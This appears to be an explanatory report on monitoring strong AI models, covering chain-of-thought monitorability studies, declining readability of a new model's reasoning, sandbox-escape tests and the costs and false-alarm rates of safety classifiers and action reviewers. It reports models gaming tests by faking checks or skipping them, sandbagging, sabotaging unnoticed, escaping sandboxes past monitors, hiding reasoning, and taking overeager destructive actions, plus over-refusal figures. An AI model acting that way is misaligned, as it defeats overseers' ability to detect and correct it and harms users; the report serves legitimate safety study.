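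*OptAgent* (2026) comes closer, testing 25 pairings of orchestrators and workers on building-operation tasks. Stronger workers brought only limited improvement under a weak orchestrator, which had to split up each task, choose the tools and order the steps. Some of the largest models also timed out or crashed when the computers were busy, so the comparison partly reflects the hardware. The limited improvement is consistent with the earlier computer-use experiment, in which a weaker manager lowered the team's scores.

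The results in *ToolOrchestra* suggest that the same manager can be in either situation, depending on the task. On Wikipedia research, training the 8B manager raised its score by 7.4 points, while replacing GPT-5 and the other worker models with the unfamiliar set lowered the trained manager's score by only 2.5. On academic questions, training added 6.5 points and changing the workers removed 15.1. In customer service, the figures were 7.9 and 31.4. Wikipedia research depends mostly on looking up the right facts in the right order, which a small model can learn to do. Academic questions need expert knowledge that the small model doesn't have, so the score depends much more on which workers the manager can call.

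## Experiments on keeping a strong model's reasoning readable

A weak model can't plan a task that requires knowledge it lacks, but it can sometimes monitor a strong model without that knowledge by reading the reasoning the strong model wrote while working. Suppose a strong model changes 40 files in a payroll program and all the tests pass, but one function now returns a fixed number instead of calculating it. A monitor that sees only the code must understand the program well enough to notice this. If the strong model also wrote that the calculation looked hard and that a fixed number would pass the tests, the monitor only has to understand that sentence.

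Having a monitor read the strong model's written reasoning takes compute but does not change the strong model's answers. Any loss of capability comes earlier, when developers choose what to build. A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down may be faster or more capable, and a developer who rejects that design gives up the advantage. Testing the finished model with and without its monitor would not reveal this loss, since both tests would use the readable model.

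### GPT-4o monitors a stronger model

In the 2025 OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model as it trained on programming tasks. The stronger model had to change code until it passed a set of tests, and it found ways to pass them without solving the task. In one case it wrote that a genuine solution would be hard, noted that it could "fudge" the result, and made a checking function always return "true".

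The paper's summary mentions o3-mini, but the detection rates come from a stronger, unnamed model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time. Two cheats spread to nearly all of the model's training tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests.

| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both cheats | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
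| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of alarms that matched one of the two cheats. GPT-4o was monitoring for any kind of cheating, so some of the other alarms may have been correct too, and the table probably overstates the share of false alarms.

Both cheats were simple enough for the researchers to find afterwards by searching the code for telltale phrases. The evidence was therefore already in the actions, and the written reasoning mainly helped GPT-4o to recognise it. Subtler cheating might leave no usable evidence in the actions. GPT-4o-mini, a still weaker programmer, also caught some of the cheating when it could read the reasoning.

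Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against such a monitor can make its reasoning less informative while the cheating continues.

### A score for monitorability

Two simple cheats in one training run cannot show how readable a model's reasoning is in general. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour. The property may be harmless, such as whether the model used a hint.

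In some tests, the researchers change one thing about a task, for example by adding a hint that the answer is B, and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. In others, the model solves a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of two theorems, and the monitor has to tell which solution the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something the researchers can check directly, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

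The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it leaves alone

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

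A score of 0.72 could still mean that a lot of legitimate work is blocked. If the model cheats in only one run in 1,000, the same monitor would raise about 10,000 alarms in 100,000 runs, and only 80 would be genuine. A developer therefore needs to know the two rates separately to work out how much capability is lost.

In tests with hints, a model may choose the hinted answer, B, even without the hint, so the researchers run each question many times with and without it. If the model picks B in 20 per cent of runs without the hint and 80 per cent with it, the hint accounts for 60 of those 80 points. The researchers have to leave out questions where the hint makes no difference, because the monitor has nothing to find in them.

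Chance can make a useless hint look effective, and this once misled OpenAI. A model's score on a test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose) fell late in training, which seemed to show that the model was becoming harder to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced most of the fall to noise, because the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then. They now use 60 per cent of the runs to choose the questions and calculate the score from the rest.

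### What makes a model easier to monitor

OpenAI found that, in almost every test, monitors did much better when they could read a model's written reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Most of the leading models it tested were fairly easy to monitor. Monitorability was very low on a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

Models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability, which rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs are too few to rule out a decline with much more training.

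Larger models tended to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. A larger network does more computing for each word it writes, so it can work out more without putting it into text. To isolate the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute ranged over a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks.

Stronger monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. The extra time helped more when monitors could read the other model's reasoning. This is encouraging for weak supervision, because a developer can give a small trusted model more time to reason even when no larger trusted model exists.

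Monitors also improved when researchers asked the strong model a follow-up question, such as whether it had actually used the hint. Most of the useful evidence was in the reasoning the model wrote before replying. Its replies to the user helped less on their own, evidently because they disclosed less than the reasoning did. Follow-up questions require extra computing only when someone wants a closer look.

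### The monitorability tax

Based on these results, developers can choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller model that has similar ability but reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more compute per answer, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

OpenAI also uses the name for a loss of ability measured at equal computing. Suppose a large model scores 70 per cent when it reasons briefly. With four times the computing, it could reason for longer and score 76, or a smaller model could reason for much longer and score 74 while being far easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model loses two points, a retention ratio of 97 per cent, even though its score is four points above the large model's original 70.

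Those numbers are invented. OpenAI describes the loss it measured only as "small". It trained each size of model once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the experiment would not support a precise figure. The tests of ability covered mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects as the training, so the loss could be larger in other subjects. OpenAI also did not account for waiting time, and a smaller model that writes much more may take longer to answer.

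This differs from the legibility tax in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment because the developer uses a different model or has the model reason for longer, and no monitor has to reward or punish the reasoning.

A monitorability tax may not always be necessary. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format, yet monitorability often rose as well. The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models.

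| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All of these, plus code | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The first column uses the best result from each early period, so luck probably inflates its scores a little. Still, the kind of training clearly mattered. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 0.64 when it was taught to follow instructions after its other training, compared with 0.54 without such training. Training on science alone made that model noticeably harder to monitor on programming questions.

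Ability and monitorability were largely independent. For some combinations of model and subject they rose together, and for others one fell as the other rose. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding about size, because OpenAI compared models of different sizes, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the training of two fixed models. A developer may therefore be able to improve monitorability by choosing suitable training tasks before giving up any ability. However, the monitor in these tests had 32 billion parameters, far more than the models whose reasoning it read, so the gains might be smaller with a weak monitor.

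### Readable reasoning can still mislead

Xiong and colleagues also found that as monitorability rose, the models' responses became more predictable and the models attended more to the question. Their answers did not depend more on the written reasoning, however, so text that helps a monitor may be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can supply that step can still follow the calculation. But a weak monitor can supply fewer missing steps than a strong one.

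*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) splits monitorability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the model's written reasoning, and coverage, which is whether that reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored well on both when solving hard problems. The researchers caution that their method measures models under ordinary conditions and cannot replace tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

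Li, Ma and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026) that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. Their first case is a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that analysed code for security flaws. When they altered the internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they altered it in random directions. This is modest evidence that the written analysis was connected to how the model reached its verdict.

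Yet a jury of three OpenAI models could not judge the analyses reliably. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, then classed each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. It agreed with human reviewers 42 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent it would have reached by always answering "correct". Across this model and two others, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one that described a memory error the code could not produce.

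In the second case, models answered factual questions that came with a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified the answers that the hint had changed, but seven attempts to locate a compact cause inside the model failed. A rule that used only the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success does not show that the reasoning text helped.

The samples are small, but the security case shows a limit on what a weak monitor can do with readable reasoning, which is much more useful for finding a stated bad intention than for finding an honest mistake. GPT-4o had to notice a model writing that it would skip the tests, while the jury had to decide whether a technical argument was right. The jury failed even though it included GPT-5.4, which is almost certainly more capable than the model it was judging.

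### Astra

All of this assumes that strong models will keep writing down much of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), written by around 40 researchers from several companies and institutes, warned that models might stop doing this. It called the ability to read a model's reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

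OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning is substantially less useful to monitors than that of earlier models, because it less often contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Letting monitors see the model's actions as well did not make up for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as finding that full-context monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

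Astra can also do far more than its predecessors when researchers stop it from writing any reasoning. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this "extremely concerning". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both men helped write the 2025 warning.

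The reporting he objected to concerned Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, which needs less computing per request. With this method, some of the reasoning steps never appear as text. Other reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately limited the visibility of the reasoning to make the model more capable, but TNW noted that the company had not confirmed this.

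OpenAI has confirmed the decline in monitorability but has been less definite about the cause. Part of the decline is that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The trade publication Forkast reports that this control, on OpenAI's measure, rose from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the written reasoning during training, and quite confident that the design does not explain the increase in control.

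That statement about the design covers only Astra's control over its text, not whether the design lets Astra solve harder problems with no text. OpenAI found, though, that the two changes were correlated.

The cause affects how much capability a developer would have to give up. If the looped design is responsible, a developer could build a similar model without it, and the main drawback would be the extra computing required. If stronger models need to write less, no design change would bring the text back. For readable reasoning, a developer would then have to use a weaker model or make the strong one write more than it needs.

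OpenAI released Astra anyway, largely because the model misbehaved less in tests. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the drop might be because Astra's reasoning is harder for the monitor to read. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because serious misbehaviour in this test included deleting data without permission, which is visible in a model's actions.

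OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In one test, just learning that a monitor was present made it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so Astra may still be unable to conceal misbehaviour that requires a lot of reasoning.

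### The UK institute's tests

The decline extends beyond one company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, forecast it in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The institute summarised these results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

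According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, whereas the best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

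These times measure how hard a problem is for a person, so they do not mean that Astra can plan 40 minutes of sabotage unseen. But a scheme that needs less reasoning than such a problem might not appear in the model's written reasoning, and a monitor could then check only its actions. When GPT-4o monitored only actions, it caught 60 per cent of the instances of two simple cheats.

AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The newest model in the test, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, reached 32 per cent.

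The 45 per cent figure leaves out the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Newer models were also better at keeping content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to. However, in separate tests for cheating, every model AISI examined tried to cheat, and models often did so without mentioning it in their reasoning.

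Good behaviour in such tests is becoming harder to interpret. In 96 per cent of runs of one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. If models behave better when they expect an audience, a monitor's record in testing will overstate how safe they are in use.

凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

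## What supervision costs in systems now in use

A monitor uses computing power even when it never interrupts anyone, and OpenAI is one of the few companies to have published an estimate of how much. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI models under test for hacking skills escaped their sandbox in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 18 August, OpenAI described a much broader monitoring system and the computing power needed to run it.

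### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI had previously focused its supervision on internal use of its leading models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. It also covers every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers. In the first, activation probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Anything suspicious goes on to increasingly expensive layers, first a model that reviews what the probes flag, then an agent that investigates, and then a final automated investigation. These layers examine the model's commands, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts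 to defeat safeguards. People respond after the final investigation.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot dismiss the alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. The work continues in the meantime, so an alarm that staff quickly dismiss causes no delay. But a real breach could continue for about an hour if both steps took the full time.

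OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent applies only to the inference compute being monitored, and the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. In reinforcement learning, a model writes attempts, which is inference, and then learns from them. If writing the attempts takes half of a run's compute, monitoring adds 10 per cent to the run's total. If the work is all inference, a company with a fixed number of chips could do five jobs with monitoring for every six it could do without.

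The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that customers would not pay it. In September, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use in Astra's release to customers, "with significant compute cost", which suggests the total has since grown.

This figure is an imperfect guide to the cost of weak supervision, because OpenAI's August account does not name the models that act as investigators. The first detectors are certainly far simpler than Astra, but the later investigators may be about as capable as the models they check. The overhead also does not measure the quality of the work. It would still be 20 per cent if the monitored model's answers had become worse, for example because the model had learned about the monitor and behaved differently.

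OpenAI also had delays and extra security work that summer that should not be counted in the 20 per cent. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned run when it published the August account. Straight after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its research clusters from running leading models in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared the jobs one at a time. Engineers built stronger sandboxes, cut risky workloads off from the internet and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". It spent some of the two-week pause extending the monitoring, so the pause was partly set-up time for supervision. But most of the security work would have been necessary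 whichever model did the monitoring.

### Why developers put a cheap check first

OpenAI can afford to inspect every token because only a small part of the activity goes on to the expensive investigators. Suppose a quick check costs 1 unit of computing and a careful one costs 20. Checking 10,000 actions carefully would cost 200,000 units. If the quick check goes first and flags 8.5 per cent of them, the careful check runs only 850 times, and the total is 10,000 + 17,000 = 27,000 units. In general,

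average cost per action = cost of quick check + share flagged × cost of careful check

The saving depends on most actions looking harmless to the quick check. If it flagged half of them, the total would rise to 110,000 units. The quick check also has to err towards flagging, because the careful check is never applied to actions that the quick one lets through.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are smaller models that stop Claude from giving dangerous help, for example with biological or chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing. The improved version raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says that the added computing costs and refusals limited how widely Anthropic could use the system. According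 to Anthropic, the successor described in that paper adds about 1 per cent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

The new design first made the classifiers more expensive, by having them read Claude's response together with the conversation that led to it. Anthropic then put lightweight classifiers in front, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the expensive ones. It also added linear probes, which take a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already calculated while writing its answer and therefore cost almost nothing. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, gives a breakdown by stage:

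| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Classifier reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Lightweight check first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probes | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a fortyfold reduction, which is about the fall from 150 to 3.5. The original overhead was 23.7 per cent, and 3.5 per cent of that is 0.8 per cent, close to the stated 1 per cent.

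The refusal rates are harder to reconcile. If the previous generation refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, the redesign cut refusals by about a third, far less than comparing 0.38 with 0.05 per cent would suggest. Anthropic may have improved the older classifiers before the redesign, or counted refusals differently.

An average over all traffic can also hide a serious loss for a few users. Suppose one request in 500 is a legitimate question about viruses, and the system mistakenly refuses only questions of this kind. If it mistakenly refuses 0.05 per cent of all requests, it refuses a quarter of these questions.

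### Models that approve a coding agent's actions

A coding agent may carry out hundreds of actions in one task, so a model that approves them could interfere with the work many times. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model approves actions in place of the user, but much routine work is exempt. The agent can read files, search text and make edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo later, without the classifier's approval. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

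According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, the classifier runs on Sonnet 4.6 whatever model the agent uses. It is therefore weaker than an agent running on Opus 5, but if the agent also runs on Sonnet 4.6, the classifier's only disadvantage is that it has less information.

OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, has a similar feature. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. An agent running on the later GPT-5.6 Sol would be stronger than the reviewer unless OpenAI had upgraded the reviewer by then. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful reviewers were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so using less compute for the reviewer sacrifices some accuracy.

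| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% (52 real cases) | 9.7% (synthetic cases) |
| Other dangerous actions missed | 5.7% (synthetic data leaks) | 0.7% (synthetic cases with planted instructions) |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised in an attempt to be helpful, such as deleting remote copies of code when asked to tidy up. The two columns come from different tests, so they don't show which product is better. With only 52 cases, Claude Code's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

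The 0.9 per cent figure for Codex is the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review rejected in a sample. Users approve many requests without reading them properly, so some of the rejections were probably right.

Codex sends far fewer actions to its reviewer, because the agent can act freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

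### How false alarms accumulate

A false alarm rate that sounds negligible for one action can affect most long tasks. If each harmless action has a 0.4 per cent chance of a wrongful block, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one block in *n* actions is

1 − 0.996ⁿ

| Harmless actions checked | First stage alone (8.5% blocked) | Both stages (0.4% blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 4% |
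| 50 | 99% | 18% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | 55% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 98% |

With only the quick first stage, most tasks would hit a block within ten checked actions. The slower second stage makes wrongful blocks rare in short tasks, but a task of 200 actions still has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one.

Codex does better on this measure because its sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so a fallible reviewer has to judge it less often. The reviewer rejected seven actions in 10,000. At that rate, a task with 200 actions of all kinds has about a 13 per cent chance of a rejection, right or wrong, and about a 6 per cent chance of one that makes the agent stop and ask.

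Real sessions seem to have fewer blocks than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10 per cent of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial. Even if every denial was wrongful, a rate of 0.4 per cent per action would produce that share of sessions after only 26 checked actions in each. Perhaps most sessions are short, or most of their actions are exempt from checking. Blocks also probably cluster in sessions where the agent is doing something the classifier rates as risky.

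If mistaken blocks cluster in certain kinds of work, most users will see few of them and a small number will see many. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how many things an action could affect and how sensitive the environment was. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 19.8 per cent, about 50 times the rate on Anthropic's ordinary traffic. Among the kinds of action that always go to the classifier, the rate was 31.9 per cent. Auto mode also let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Both the agent and the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, so a difference in ability cannot explain these errors. An engineer who maintains shared servers should expect many more interruptions than one who writes code for a new website.

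### What happens after a block

A wrongful block does much less damage if the agent can find another way to do the job. Anthropic reports that after a wrongful block in Claude Code, the agent has to retry once and usually finds an alternative. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex recovered from more than half of the denials it received.

Suppose an agent faces Claude Code's false alarm rate and recovers from four blocks in seven, as in the Codex example. The chance that a task of 200 actions meets a block the agent cannot get past is then 29 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if it never recovers. If it recovers from nine blocks in ten, the chance is 8 per cent. Such a block does not necessarily make the task fail, because a user at the keyboard can approve the action in a few seconds.

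Users are often away, since one reason to use auto mode is to leave an agent working overnight. Claude Code stops and asks a person to step in after three denials in a row or 20 in one session, and if it is running without a user interface, it ends the process. Three wrongful denials in a row would almost never happen if they were independent, but a blocked agent will often try something similar. If each of its next two attempts had a 30 per cent chance of being blocked, about one wrongful denial in eleven would stop the work.

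The limit of 20 also matters more as tasks get longer. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent reaches the limit after about 5,000 checked actions, even if it recovers from every block. The rule is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want, but on a long enough job it would also stop an agent that had done nothing wrong.

Recovery can also hide a loss of quality. For example, the classifier might block an agent's command to test a change on a shared server. The agent then runs a smaller set of tests on the user's own computer, they pass, and it reports that the change works. A company would count this as a successful recovery after one retry, but the full tests might have revealed a bug.

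### What companies compare their monitors with

Anthropic's evidence that auto mode helps users comes mostly from comparisons with manual approval. Anthropic reports that at businesses that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Some of that difference could be because the most active programmers switched first. Manual approval is also slow because the agent has to wait for someone to press a button, so replacing it with an automatic check can raise output even if the agent is still slower than it would be unsupervised.

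Many users already work with no supervision. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Other users write rules so broad that they have the same effect. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Delay therefore also reduces supervision, because users who lose patience with a supervisor switch it off. The extra computing matters less to most of them now, because in August Anthropic stopped charging customers on most plans for the classifier, although Anthropic still pays for running it.

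People who bypass the checks probably differ from those who don't in their experience and in the work they do, which would limit the value of the unsupervised sessions as a baseline. Assigning the same tasks to both modes would avoid this problem. Anthropic commissioned a safety test of this kind from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions, ten times each, both with auto mode and with the checks bypassed. None of the attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. With the checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent.

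That test measured whether the attacks succeeded. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of its approval model reports a similar test of ordinary programming, in which the same agent completes the same tasks with and without supervision, let alone a non-inferiority test. Their false alarm rates measure how often the supervisor interferes, but not whether the finished code is worse as a result.
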